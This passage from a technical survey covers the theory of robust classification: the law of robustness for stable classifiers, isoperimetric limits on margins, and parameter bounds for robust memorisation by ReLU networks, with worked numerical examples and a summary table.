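for an absolute constant $K$. Large classes can usually match random signs well. Here the class can be as large as $e^{nd}$ before the second term reaches order 1, provided that its members are stable.

This bound limits the test error of stable classifiers, but it also limits how stable a classifier can be if it fits noise. Let $R^*$ be the lowest test error of any classifier in $\mathcal{F}$, and suppose that $R^* \ge \varepsilon$. If $n$ is large enough, then with high probability every classifier in the class with training error at most $R^* - \varepsilon$ has

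$$S(f) < \max\left\{\frac{3K}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\ \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\varepsilon}}\right\}.$$

With $p \approx n$, both terms are of order $1/\sqrt d$ for fixed $\varepsilon$. For $S$ to stay constant as $d$ grows, $p$ must be of order $nd$. The bound never falls below the second term, so shrinking the class further has little effect once the first term is smaller than the second.

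The paper doesn't compute $K$, whose size matters a lot. For example, MNIST digits have $d = 784$ pixels. With inputs of length about 1, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and $K$ and $c$ both equal to 1, the first term at $p = n$ would be $30/28 \approx 1.07$ and the floor about 0.20. An upper limit of 1.07 on the average margin rules out very little when the inputs have length about 1. So this theorem, like the one for smooth functions, gives only the scaling.

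This theorem is broader than the one for smooth functions in one respect. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem requires noise in the labels, but here $R^*$ can also be positive because the class is misspecified, meaning that none of its members matches the true rule. Suppose the labels contain no noise but the best network of some small architecture still gets 5% of new inputs wrong. If another network of that architecture fits the training data exactly, the theorem applies to it with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Enlarging the architecture may bring $R^*$ down to zero, and then the theorem no longer applies.

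### The proof through the signed distance

To reuse the proof for smooth functions, von Berg and colleagues replace the classifier with its signed distance to the boundary:

$$d_f(x) = \begin{cases} +h_f(x) & \text{if } f(x) = +1,\\ -h_f(x) & \text{if } f(x) = -1.\end{cases}$$

The sign of $d_f$ is the classifier's label. Moving an input by a distance $t$ changes $d_f$ by at most $t$, even across the boundary, where it passes through zero. So $d_f$ has Lipschitz constant 1, however wild the boundary is. (The proof follows the straight line between two inputs, so that line has to stay inside the input space. This is a bit more than the connectedness that the paper assumes. On a sphere the line leaves the space, but the constant is still at most $\pi/2$, so only the constants in the theorem change.)

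To smooth the jump in $f$, we divide $d_f$ by $S/2$ and clip the result to the range from $-1$ to $+1$. The resulting function $F$ has Lipschitz constant $2/S$ and agrees with $f$ at every input whose margin is at least $S/2$. Bubeck and Sellke's argument then gives a bound of order $\frac{2}{S}\sqrt{cp/(nd)}$ on how well the best of $e^p$ such functions can follow random signs, so $1/S$ in effect takes the place of $L$.

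The remaining inputs, where $F$ and $f$ differ, have margins below $S/2$. The margin $h_f$ has Lipschitz constant 1, so by isoperimetry it rarely falls far below its mean. Since that mean is above $S$, the share of inputs with margins below $S/2$ is at most $2\exp(-dS^2/8c)$. With $d = 784$ and $c = 1$, this is about 4% for $S = 0.2$ and less than one in ten billion for $S = 0.5$.

The law follows from the complexity bound if the threshold for $S$ is set high enough that the classifiers above it have complexity at most $\varepsilon/3$. With enough data, the training error of each of these classifiers is less than $\varepsilon$ below its test error. Since the test error is at least $R^*$, the training error must be greater than $R^* - \varepsilon$. Any classifier with a training error of $R^* - \varepsilon$ or lower must therefore be below the threshold.

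Using the signed distance gives the full factor of $d$. A cruder argument in the paper, which works with $f$ directly on the inputs with large margins, gives a requirement of only $n\sqrt d$. Slides by von Berg and colleagues still list closing this gap as a concern, along with whether restricting the theorem to finite classes is too limiting.

### Infinite classes and scores near zero

A network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class. The grid over the parameters in the proof for smooth functions works because nearby parameters give nearby functions, but they don't always give nearby classifiers. Von Berg and colleagues use the example

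$$g_w(x) = w\tanh(x), \qquad -1 \le w \le 1,$$

where $\tanh$ is a smooth increasing function with the same sign as $x$. The label is the sign of $g_w(x)$. For every $w$ other than zero, the only boundary point is $x = 0$, so class stability is high. But $w = 0.001$ and $w = -0.001$ give opposite labels to every input except zero, so a grid point at one says nothing about the other.

This particular class is harmless, since it contains only two classifiers once we leave out $w = 0$. But we can easily build a harmful one from the one-parameter family that Bubeck and Sellke used to show that smooth functions need bounded weights. Its parameter ranges up to an enormous number $N$. If we divide both the parameter and the score by $N$, the labels and margins stay the same, but the parameter now lies between 0 and 1 and the score changes slowly as the parameter changes. This class has $p = 1$ and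 well-behaved parameters, yet it contains a classifier that fits noisy labels with large margins. Von Berg and colleagues ask in their slides whether a law for infinite classes could keep $S$ itself, and the answer is no if we assume only the usual bounds on the parameters.

They use a stricter measure instead, the normalised co-stability of the score:

$$\bar S^*(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}|g(x)|}{L(g)}.$$

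This result also requires that scores lie between $-1$ and $+1$ and have finite Lipschitz constants, that the parameters come from a set of diameter at most $W$, and that the score changes at a rate of at most $J$ as the parameters change. The law then has the same form as before, except that $\bar S^*$ replaces $S$ and $p$ is multiplied by $\log(1 + 60WJ/\tilde\varepsilon)$, where $\tilde\varepsilon$ is the grid spacing.

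The grid spacing matters because the complexity bound has an additional term of order $J\tilde\varepsilon/\mathbb{E}|g|$ for the error the grid introduces. The published corollary omits this term and allows any $\tilde\varepsilon$, but its proof only works if the grid is fine enough to keep the term small. Rescaling a score doesn't change $\bar S^*$, but it changes how fine the grid must be. In the harmful class the scores have size $1/N$, so the logarithm is of order $\log N$ and the law is vacuous, as it should be.

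There is also a logical gap between this result and the one for finite classes. Normalised co-stability $\bar S^*$ is a lower bound on class stability $S$, so proving that $\bar S^*$ is small does not prove that $S$ is small. For example, a score with one very steep region far from the data has a small $\bar S^*$ even if every input is far from the boundary.

For networks on actual computers, we can avoid the problem by using the finite theorem. With 32-bit weights, $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is at most about $22p$, so the law for $S$ applies directly, with a constant worse by a factor of $\sqrt{22} \approx 4.7$. This argument needs no bounds on the weights and no Lipschitz scores. As von Berg and colleagues note, it therefore covers networks with discontinuous activations, and also transformers, whose attention layers generally have no finite Lipschitz constant. With more than two classes, they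 treat each class against all the others, which weakens the complexity bound by a factor equal to the number of classes.

### A limit that applies at every model size

Under the law, a small model that fits noise can't have high class stability. This is only interesting if a large model can, which isn't the case on some distributions.

As an illustration, draw inputs from the Gaussian $N(0, I/d)$, whose samples have length close to 1, and let the label be the sign of the first coordinate. The boundary is a flat plane through the origin, and the margin at $x$ is $|x_1|$, so

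$$S = \mathbb{E}|x_1| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} \approx \frac{0.8}{\sqrt d}.$$

With $d = 784$ this is 0.028, about 3% of the length of an input. A more complex boundary can't improve on it. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to bound the share of inputs within any given distance of a change of label. Their bound holds for every classifier, and flat boundaries attain it. So every classifier that gives each label to half of this distribution has $S \le 0.8/\sqrt d$, regardless of how many parameters it has.

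Other work reaches similar conclusions for other distributions. For data on a sphere, the limits on robustness in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) don't depend on the shape of the class boundary. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) treats two Gaussian classes and shows, for a restricted family of decision regions, that a nearly optimal robust classifier must be close to a half-space, so the flexibility of deep networks brings no clear benefit in that setting.

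This is because the signed distance $d_f$ has Lipschitz constant 1, so on an isoperimetric distribution it stays within a few multiples of $\sqrt{c/d}$ of its mean for nearly every input. If the mean is close to zero, nearly all margins are small. If the mean is far from zero, $d_f$ has the same sign for nearly every input, so the classifier gives nearly all of them the same label. On $N(0, I/784)$, a classifier that gives its rarer label to 10% of inputs has $S$ of at most 0.049. For $S = 0.9$, the rarer label must have probability around $10^{-140}$ or less.

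So if two balanced classes share a single isoperimetric distribution, no accurate classifier has $S$ much above $1/\sqrt d$, however many parameters it has. Saying that large margins "require" $nd$ parameters in this case is therefore true but misleading.

The same geometry limits the distance to a model's mistakes. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved that for any model that misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the unit sphere, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about $z_\mu/\sqrt d$, where $z_\mu$ is the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability $\mu$. At $d = 500$, this bound is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. They also trained a network that made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but their attack still found mistakes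 at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the sphere.

Whether these limits apply to natural images depends on how those images are distributed. Fawzi and colleagues extend their limit to images that a smooth function generates from a Gaussian vector, with the dimension of that vector replacing the number of pixels. They point out that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional input, because the limit would then apply to people too. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly cautions against applying the sphere results to real images, which aren't uniform on a sphere and may lie near a structured surface of low dimension. A low effective dimension also makes the limit less strict. With 20 dimensions instead of 784, the flat boundary above has $S \approx 0.18$.

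### One true label and some exceptions

The law does impose a constraint in a second example. Inputs are drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, the true label is always $+1$, and 10% of the labels are flipped at random in both the training and test data. A classifier that always answers $+1$ then has a test error of 10%, the lowest possible.

A classifier can fit the training labels exactly by answering $-1$ inside a ball of radius 0.5 around each flipped training point and $+1$ everywhere else. Like the bumps in the earlier construction, the balls are too small to reach any other training point, and storing their centres takes about $0.1nd$ numbers. A new input typically lies about $\sqrt 2$ from each centre, so it is about 0.9 from the nearest ball when $d$ is very large. With $d = 784$ and 1,000 flipped points, the nearest centre is somewhat closer and the margin is about 0.83. This classifier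 fits all the noise with $S$ near 0.9, and its test error stays at 10% because new inputs almost never fall inside a ball.

Could a much smaller class do the same? A direct count says no, and for this example it gives better constants than the general theorem. Take a classifier with $S = 0.9$, fixed before anyone sees the data. By isoperimetry, with $c \approx 1$ for the sphere, its rarer label has probability of at most about $e^{-dS^2/2}$. To fit the training data, it needs all $0.1n$ flipped points to land in that tiny region, which happens with probability of at most about

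$$\exp\!\left(-0.1n\cdot\frac{dS^2}{2}\right) \approx e^{-0.04nd}.$$

So the class must contain at least about $e^{0.04nd}$ classifiers. The exponent is within a small factor of the $0.1nd$ numbers in the construction, but a 32-bit weight can add up to 22 to $\log|\mathcal{F}|$, so the lower bound on the number of such weights is about 22 times smaller than $0.04nd$.

This requirement is proportional to the share of flipped labels. The corollary of von Berg and colleagues gives a requirement proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so it probably understates what a stable fit needs when few labels are wrong. The first requirement is also proportional to $S^2$. For $S = 0.1$ and $d = 784$ it is less than $n$, so a model with modest margins would not have to be overparameterised even on this noisy dataset.

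Misspecification can have the same effect as label noise. With the earlier Gaussian inputs, labelled by the sign of $x_1$ with no flips, a classifier can predict $+1$ inside a ball around each training point labelled $+1$ and $-1$ everywhere else. It has about $0.5nd$ parameters, zero training error and $S$ near 0.9, but its test error is about 50% because it predicts $-1$ for almost every new input. The flat boundary makes no errors, although its margins are roughly thirty times smaller. A classifier with enough parameters to store the training data can therefore have high class stability and fit that data perfectly, yet be useless on new inputs.

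### Separated clusters, and what an average can hide

For a classifier to be both accurate and stable on balanced classes, the inputs need to form separate groups, each consisting mostly of one class. Gilmer and colleagues' dataset is a simple case, with two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 and one class on each. A classifier that compares the length of the input with 1.15 classifies every point correctly with a margin of 0.15, in any dimension, using a single parameter, so stability can require very few parameters when the labels are clean and the model is suitable.

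Flipping 10% of the labels on both spheres changes this. The one-parameter rule is still the best classifier, but a model now has to add exceptions to fit the training data, and the count from the previous example applies on each sphere. Fitting the flipped labels while keeping large margins on both spheres takes a number of parameters proportional to $nd$. The claim that robust classification needs about $nd$ parameters is therefore substantive in situations like this one, where the clusters are high-dimensional and far enough apart for large margins to exist, and where the model fits labels that the best available rule gets wrong. How closely photographs resemble this situation is an open question, and von Berg and colleagues list the isoperimetry of real data among the things still to test.

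Their theorem assumes a single isoperimetric distribution, and they add in a footnote that the framework extends readily to mixtures. With their definition of class stability, that extension needs a qualification. For example, the inputs could be split equally between two unit spheres in high dimension whose centres are 5 apart, with label noise only on the second. A classifier with about $n$ parameters can give one label to everything near the first sphere and memorise the labels on the second with tiny margins. Inputs on the first sphere are at least 3 from any change of label, so $S$ is at least about 1.5, even though the classifier fits all the noise. A law for mixtures therefore has to bound the stability of the least stable component, because the overall average can stay high however large $d$ is.

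Even on a single distribution, $S$ gives little information about individual training points. In the flipped-label example, shrinking the balls from radius 0.5 to 0.01 raises $S$ from about 0.9 to about 1.4, because new inputs are then further from the nearest ball. It also reduces the margin at each flipped training point from 0.5 to 0.01, and a perturbation of that size is enough to undo the fit. Class stability averages over new inputs, and the flipped training points have no weight in that average. Robust memorisation is a separate requirement that the classifier give the right label throughout a ball of fixed radius around every training point.

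## Constructions and counting arguments: how many parameters are enough

Robust memorisation is simpler than the problems in the previous sections because it doesn't depend on label noise or the input distribution. The only assumption is that training points with different labels lie some distance apart. The classifier must give every point in a ball around each training point the same label as that training point, and its behaviour outside these balls doesn't matter. The aim is to find the smallest ReLU network that can robustly memorise every such training set, with weights chosen for each set.

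### The robustness ratio

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, describe the difficulty of a robust fit with a single number. Let $\epsilon$ be half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels, and let $\mu$ be the radius of the balls. The robustness ratio is

$$\rho = \mu/\epsilon.$$

Suppose the training set consists of pictures of cats and dogs, and the closest cat and dog are 4 apart, so $\epsilon = 2$. Two pictures of cats can be arbitrarily close together. Balls of radius 0.5 give $\rho = 0.25$. Balls of radius 1.9 give $\rho = 0.95$, and the two around the closest pair almost touch. Above $\rho = 1$ they would overlap, and no classifier could be correct throughout both. Only the ratio of $\mu$ to $\epsilon$ matters, because multiplying every pixel value by 255 multiplies both equally, and a network can absorb the change in its first-layer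 weights.

The closest pair of points with different labels determines $\epsilon$ for the whole dataset. Adding a mislabelled near-copy of a dog, 0.4 away from the original, reduces $\epsilon$ to 0.2. For a radius of 0.19, the ratio of radius to $\epsilon$ then rises from 0.095 to 0.95, and robust classification at a radius of 0.5 becomes impossible.

### Fitting the points alone: from n parameters to √n

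With a radius of zero, the problem is ordinary memorisation, and the two-layer network of Zhang and colleagues, with $2n + d$ weights, is always enough. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a network with only about $\sqrt n$ parameters, up to logarithms, can memorise any $n$ points that satisfy a mild separation condition. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, generalised the construction. The network projects the inputs onto a line and divides them into roughly $\sqrt n$ blocks of neighbours. For each block it stores two very long numbers, one with digits that list the points' positions and the other with digits that list their labels. Given an input, it finds the right block, reads the digits layer by layer until a position matches, and outputs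 that point's label.

The number of parameters needed to memorise $n$ binary labels depends on how many bits each weight has. A network with $p$ weights of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{pb}$ settings, and the labels can form $2^n$ patterns, so fitting every pattern requires $pb \ge n$. With $n = 10{,}000$, a network with 100 weights needs at least 100 bits per weight, and a network with 32-bit weights needs at least 313 of them. Vardi and colleagues prove that such high precision is necessary and sufficient for memorising with fewer than order $n$ parameters. Using fewer but more precise weights is a milder version of the one-parameter counterexample to the law for smooth functions.

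The number of parameters needed also depends on how far apart the points are. Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that if the points may be exponentially close together (at distances below $e^{-cn}$ for some constant $c$), a network needs at least $n/6$ parameters at any precision. Yang and Yang cover intermediate separations. For inputs in the unit ball at least $\delta$ apart, with $d$ fixed and few classes, the network needs about $\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}$ parameters. This rises from near $\sqrt n$ when $\delta$ is polynomially small to order $n$ when it is exponentially small.

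### Lower bounds from the VC dimension

The VC dimension of a class of two-label classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of labels. For ReLU networks with $p$ parameters, it is at most of order $p^2$. If these networks can memorise any labelling of any $n$ separated points, their VC dimension is at least $n$, so $p$ must be at least of order $\sqrt n$, which matches the construction above.

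Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that robust memorisation raises the required VC dimension from order $n$ to order $nd$. The parameter count must then be at least of order $\sqrt{nd}$, a bound that Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) state explicitly in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. Neither group determined how large $\rho$ must be for these bounds to hold. Kim and colleagues did, and their proof also shows where the factor $d$ comes from.

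Let $e_1, \dots, e_k$ be the unit vectors along the $k$ coordinate axes, and let $s = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$ be any pattern of signs. The training set has one point labelled $+1$ at $s$ and one labelled $-1$ at $-s$. These are $2\sqrt k$ apart, so $\epsilon = \sqrt k$. If $s_j = +1$, then $e_j$ matches $s$ in coordinate $j$ and differs from it by 1 in each of the other $k-1$, so it lies at distance $\sqrt{k-1}$ from $s$. If $s_j = -1$, it lies at the same distance from $-s$. A network that is robust on balls of radius $\sqrt{k-1}$ around the two training points must therefore give every $e_j$ the label $s_j$.

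So by moving two training points, we can control the labels of $k$ other points. With $n/2$ widely spaced pairs, we control about $nk/2$. The radius corresponds to $\rho = \sqrt{1 - 1/k}$, which gives

$$\text{VC dimension} \ge \left\lfloor \frac n2 \right\rfloor \left\lfloor \frac{1}{1-\rho^2} \right\rfloor, \qquad p \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}},$$

for $\rho$ up to $\sqrt{1-1/d}$, where the bound on $p$ reaches $\sqrt{nd}$.

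The $\sqrt{nd}$ bound applies only when the balls nearly touch. With $d = 100$, the full factor of $d$ appears only when $\rho \ge 0.995$. At $\rho = 0.9$ each pair controls 5 points instead of 100, and below about 0.71 it controls only one, so the argument gives nothing beyond ordinary memorisation.

The bound is also weak for shallow networks, because only very deep networks reach a VC dimension near $p^2$. Gao and colleagues quote a tighter limit of order $Hp\log p$ for a network with $H$ layers. If $H$ is fixed, a VC dimension of $nd$ requires $p$ to be of order $nd$, up to a logarithmic factor. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $d = 100$, ignoring constants, the network therefore needs about 1,000 parameters if its depth is unlimited, and not far below 1,000,000 if it has only a few layers.

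### Networks that fit whole balls

The constructions of Kim and colleagues start with a random projection from $d$ dimensions to $m$. This shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, but the projected balls keep their full radius. Balls with different labels are sure to stay apart only if

$$\rho \le \frac25\sqrt{\frac md},$$

so the network has to keep about $\rho^2 d$ dimensions, and never fewer than about $\log n$.

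When $\rho$ is above $1/(5\sqrt d)$, their network has about $n$ layers, each about $\rho^2 d$ neurons wide. Each layer has about $\rho^4 d^2$ weights, so the network has about $nd^2\rho^4$ parameters in total. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $d = 100$, this is about 10,000 parameters at $\rho = 0.1$, 6.25 million at $\rho = 0.5$ and 100 million as $\rho$ approaches 1.

When $\rho$ is at most $1/(5n\sqrt d)$, about $\sqrt n$ parameters are enough (plus order $d$ for the connections to the input), as in ordinary memorisation. The network projects the data to about $\log n$ dimensions and divides the space into a grid, shifted so that no ball crosses a wall. Such a shift always exists if the balls are small enough. In each coordinate, keeping one point at least $1/(3n)$ of a cell away from the walls rules out a share $2/(3n)$ of the possible shifts, so all $n$ points together rule out at most two thirds.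 The network then numbers the cells and memorises the label for each occupied cell. Robustness therefore takes almost no extra parameters, but only for tiny balls. In the example, $\rho$ can be at most two millionths, which is a radius of 0.000004 for the cats and dogs.

For values of $\rho$ between these two ranges, some balls have to cross walls. Kim and colleagues handle the points in groups, with a different shift for each group, and use about $nd^{1/4}\rho^{1/2}$ parameters. However, a ReLU network is continuous, so its output can't jump at a wall, and it gives wrong answers in a thin strip beside it. They can make the strip as small a share of each ball as they like, so a random perturbation would almost never land in it, but an adversary can choose one that does. The result therefore covers only random noise, unless the network also has discontinuous threshold activations, which remove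 the error. For worst-case robustness with ReLU alone, the best upper bound in this range is about $n$, which Kim and colleagues obtain by counting the parameters in an earlier construction from *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025).

All of these counts omit constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the ratio of the dataset's diameter to its separation. They also include weights that are zero, but Li and colleagues count only nonzero weights and find that about $nd$ are enough when $\rho < 1/2$. Their network can be about $nd$ neurons wide, with most possible connections absent, so its full weight matrices would have far more than $nd$ entries.

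### How wide the network must be

Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound that has little to do with the number of examples. They label the $d$ points $e_1, \dots, e_d$ "1" and the origin "2". Each $e_j$ is at distance 1 from the origin, so $\epsilon = 1/2$ and the balls have radius $\rho/2$. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows. If $Wx = Wx'$, the network gives $x$ and $x'$ the same label, so $Wx$ and $Wx'$ must differ whenever $x$ is in the ball around some $e_j$ and $x'$ is in the ball around the origin.

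The differences $x - x'$ fill a ball of radius $\rho$ around $e_j$, and this ball must avoid the null space of $W$ (the set of vectors that $W$ sends to zero). That space has dimension at least $d - m$. The squared distances from $e_1, \dots, e_d$ to it add up to at most $m$, so at least one of these points lies within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of it. Hence

$$\rho \le \sqrt{m/d}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m \ge \rho^2 d.$$

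When $n > d$, this lower bound matches the width of their construction up to logarithms, so the required width is essentially known. The bound also implies that the first layer alone has at least $\rho^2 d^2$ weights. For $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, that is about 2.4 million at $\rho = 0.5$, so a fully connected network that can robustly memorise every dataset of this size must be overparameterised. This conclusion follows from a difficult set of 3,073 points that needs a wide first layer, and it holds only if zero weights count as parameters.

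Egosi and colleagues' result concerns how width depends on $n$, so it does not conflict with this, although their title seems to. They show that a network of width $k < d$ can robustly memorise every dataset if $\rho$ is at most of order $\sqrt{k/d}\; n^{-2/k}$, and that it fails on some dataset if $\rho > 4832\, n^{-2/k}$. A simple heuristic gives the exponent. A random projection to $k$ dimensions shrinks a given distance to a fraction $t$ of its typical length with probability of order $t^k$. There are about $n^2$ pairs of points, so avoiding this for every pair requires $n^2t^k < 1$, or $t < n^{-2/k}$.

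At constant width, the guaranteed radius therefore shrinks as the dataset grows. At $k = 2\ln n$, the factor $n^{-2/k}$ equals $1/e$, so logarithmic width gives a radius that doesn't depend on $n$, though it can still be as small as order $1/\sqrt d$. At $\rho = 0.5$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the first layer needs at least 768 neurons for any number of examples above $d$. The constant 4,832 also makes the impossibility result purely asymptotic. For a network of width 12, as in Vardi and colleagues' construction, the result rules out no ratio below 1 until $n$ exceeds about $10^{22}$.

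For $n = 10{,}000$, $d = 100$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the lower bounds of Kim and colleagues together give a minimum of about 2,700 parameters, again ignoring constants. Their construction uses 6.25 million. If weights can have unlimited precision, nobody knows where the true requirement lies between these two figures.

### What changes when weights have 32 bits

For networks on actual computers, we can close much of this gap with the counting argument from the proofs for smooth functions. Suppose we fix a network and then draw $n$ random points on the unit sphere with coin-toss labels. Call an input safely positive if the network outputs $+1$ throughout the ball of radius $r$ around it, and safely negative if it outputs $-1$ throughout. Safely positive and safely negative inputs must be at least $2r$ apart, or their balls would overlap. By isoperimetry, the smaller of two sets that far apart has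 probability at most about $e^{-dr^2/2}$. The network can fit the data robustly only if all of the roughly $n/2$ training points with the corresponding label land in that smaller set, which happens with probability at most about $e^{-ndr^2/4}$.

With at most about $e^{22p}$ settings of the weights, as before, a fit is very unlikely unless $p \gtrsim ndr^2/88$. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about $\sqrt2$ apart, so $r \approx 0.7\rho$ and

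$$p \gtrsim \frac{\rho^2 nd}{176}.$$

Unlike the VC argument, this gives a factor of $d$ at any constant $\rho$. For points like these, bumps around the stored inputs achieve a constant $\rho$ with about $nd$ numbers, so $nd$ is the right order at fixed precision. The bound's constant factor is small, however. At $\rho = 0.5$, the bound is about 1,400 for $n = 10{,}000$ and $d = 100$, which is less than $n$, and about 218,000 for the $n$ and $d$ of CIFAR-10, which is more than $n$.

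The table lists the main thresholds, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. "Separated" means that differently labelled points are a positive distance apart and the ratio of the dataset's diameter to its separation isn't exponentially large.

| Parameters | Data | Weights | Robustness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt n$ | Every separated dataset | About $\sqrt n$ bits each | None, or $\rho \le 1/(5n\sqrt d)$ | Necessary and sufficient |
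| $n$ | Any distinct points | Unlimited precision | None | Sufficient, and necessary if points may be exponentially close |
| $n$ | Every separated dataset | Unlimited precision | $\rho$ up to about $1/\sqrt d$ | Sufficient |
| $\sqrt{nd}$ | Every separated dataset | Unlimited precision | $\rho \ge \sqrt{1-1/d}$ | Necessary |
| $\rho^2d^2$, for $n > d$ | Every separated dataset | Unlimited precision, zeros counted | Any $\rho$ below 1 | Necessary |
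| $nd$ | Every separated dataset | Only nonzero weights counted | $\rho < 1/2$ | Sufficient |
| $nd^2\rho^4$ | Every separated dataset | About $n$ bits each, zeros counted | $\rho$ from $1/(5\sqrt d)$ to 1 | Sufficient |
| $\rho^2nd$ | Random points on a sphere, random labels | Fixed number of bits | Constant $\rho$ | Necessary |
| $nd$ | Isoperimetric inputs, noisy labels | Size polynomial in $n$ and $d$ | Constant $L$ over the whole input space | Necessary |

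The $\sqrt n$ and $nd$ results can both hold for the same dataset. For example, random points on a sphere with coin-toss labels are well separated, so a network with about $\sqrt n$ parameters can fit them, even with tiny balls around each point. But its weights need more bits than the fixed-precision counting argument allows, and its Lipschitz constant may be enormous because its output can change extremely fast between the balls. The $\sqrt{nd}$ and $nd$ results are also compatible, since they are lower and upper bounds on the same unknown quantity. Part of the difference between $nd$ and $nd^2$ comes from whether zero weights are counted as parameters.

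Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training on a sufficiently wide network brings the loss under the training attack within $\tau$ of the lowest robust loss near the starting weights. For a two-layer network with smooth activations, this takes a width of order $R^4/\tau^2$, where $R$ is how far the weights may move. With $R = 10$ and $\tau = 0.1$, that is about a million neurons. The $R$ their analysis needs for a robust fit can grow exponentially with $d$, though they believe the real requirement is smaller. Their guarantee covers only the attack used in training.

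### New inputs can require exponential size

For robust test error, Li and colleagues prove a very different kind of bound, in which $n$ doesn't appear at all. They consider two classes of inputs in the unit cube, at least $2\epsilon$ apart, and an adversary whose perturbations are smaller than $\epsilon$. A perfectly robust classifier then exists, since one can compare the distances from an input to the two classes. Yet for some such classes, every ReLU network with fewer than about

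$$\left(\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\right)^{(d-1)/6}$$

parameters has robust test error above a fixed positive constant. This is true even for some classes that a flat plane separates, for which an efficient algorithm can learn an accurate (but not robust) linear classifier from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

The proof places a grid of points on the plane $x_d = 1/2$, with $K \approx 1/(2\epsilon)$ positions along each of the other $d-1$ axes. It gives each point an arbitrary label and moves it slightly above the plane if the label is $+1$, or slightly below if it is $-1$. Points with different labels sit at different grid positions, so they are still at least $2\epsilon$ apart. A linear classifier can separate the labels using the vertical offset. But the adversary can erase this offset by pushing a point back onto the plane, so a robust classifier must determine the label from the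 grid position alone.

If one network architecture could do this perfectly for every labelling, its VC dimension would be at least $K^{d-1}$, the number of grid points. Li and colleagues extend the argument to networks that misclassify 10% of the points. They count the labellings that such networks produce on half of the grid, and they let each labelling have its own architecture by embedding all networks with $M$ parameters in a single one with about $M^3$. This larger network has a VC dimension at most of order $M^6$, which gives the 6 in the exponent. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 100$, the grid has $5^{99} \approx 10^{69}$ points and the bound is around $3 \times 10^{11}$ parameters.

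This worst case is especially hard because the labels on the grid follow no pattern. A training set of $n$ examples contains the labels of at most $n$ of the $10^{69}$ grid positions, so no learning method could do well against this adversary, whatever the size of its model. The flat plane also helps little, because the points lie much closer to it than the adversary can move them. If the gap around the plane were wider than the perturbations, the plane itself would be a robust classifier with about $d$ parameters. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power explains the poor robust test accuracy of real networks, but their theorem only shows that some classes are this hard, and gives no reason to think that photographs are among them.

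They also consider data on a $k$-dimensional surface inside the input space. The sufficient size is then exponential in $k$, up to a factor of $\log d$ in the exponent, rather than in $d$. But this upper bound covers only perturbations that stay on the surface, while an adversary who edits pixels can leave it. Their lower bound for such data is of order

$$\left(2\epsilon\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}.$$

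This is also exponential in $k$ when $\epsilon$ is small enough, but it can be small in practice. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that MNIST digits have about 10 effective dimensions. With $k = 10$ and $d = 784$, the formula gives about 5,700 parameters for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and less than one for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

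## Theory of test error: generalisation bounds and solvable models

The worst-case result of Li and colleagues shows that some robust classification problems need extremely large models. It doesn't show whether a model large enough to fit its training data robustly will also do well on new inputs. Two kinds of theory address this question. Generalisation bounds limit the gap between training and test error for every classifier in a class at once, while solvable models give the test error of the particular classifier that training selects.

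### The stability bound as a guarantee about test error

The complexity bound that von Berg and colleagues used to prove their law also limits the generalisation gap directly. If every classifier in a finite class has class stability above $S$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ all of them satisfy

$$R(f) - \hat R(f) \le K\max\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\ \frac1S\sqrt{\frac{cp}{nd}},\ 2e^{-dS^2/8c}\right\} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

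The gap is therefore small when $S$ is large compared with $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. Apart from constants, the middle term is the classical $\sqrt{p/n}$ with $p$ replaced by $p/(dS^2)$. For example, suppose $n = 10{,}000$, $d = 1{,}000$, $p = 40{,}000$, $S = 0.5$, and $K$ and $c$ are both 1. The classical term is then 2, which is useless as a bound on an error rate. The middle term replaces 40,000 with 160, which reduces it to 0.13. So a classifier with four times as many parameters as examples can have a small gap if it is stable.

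This guarantee becomes much weaker for classifiers that fit noise. Let $R^*$ be the lowest test error in the class. A classifier with training error of at most $R^* - \varepsilon$ has a gap of at least $\varepsilon$, since its test error can't be below $R^*$. Any valid upper bound on its gap must therefore be at least $\varepsilon$. The law of robustness follows, because a stable fit to the noise is possible only at sizes where the bound no longer guarantees a gap below $\varepsilon$. Making the model larger at the same $S$ permits the fit but also weakens the guarantee.

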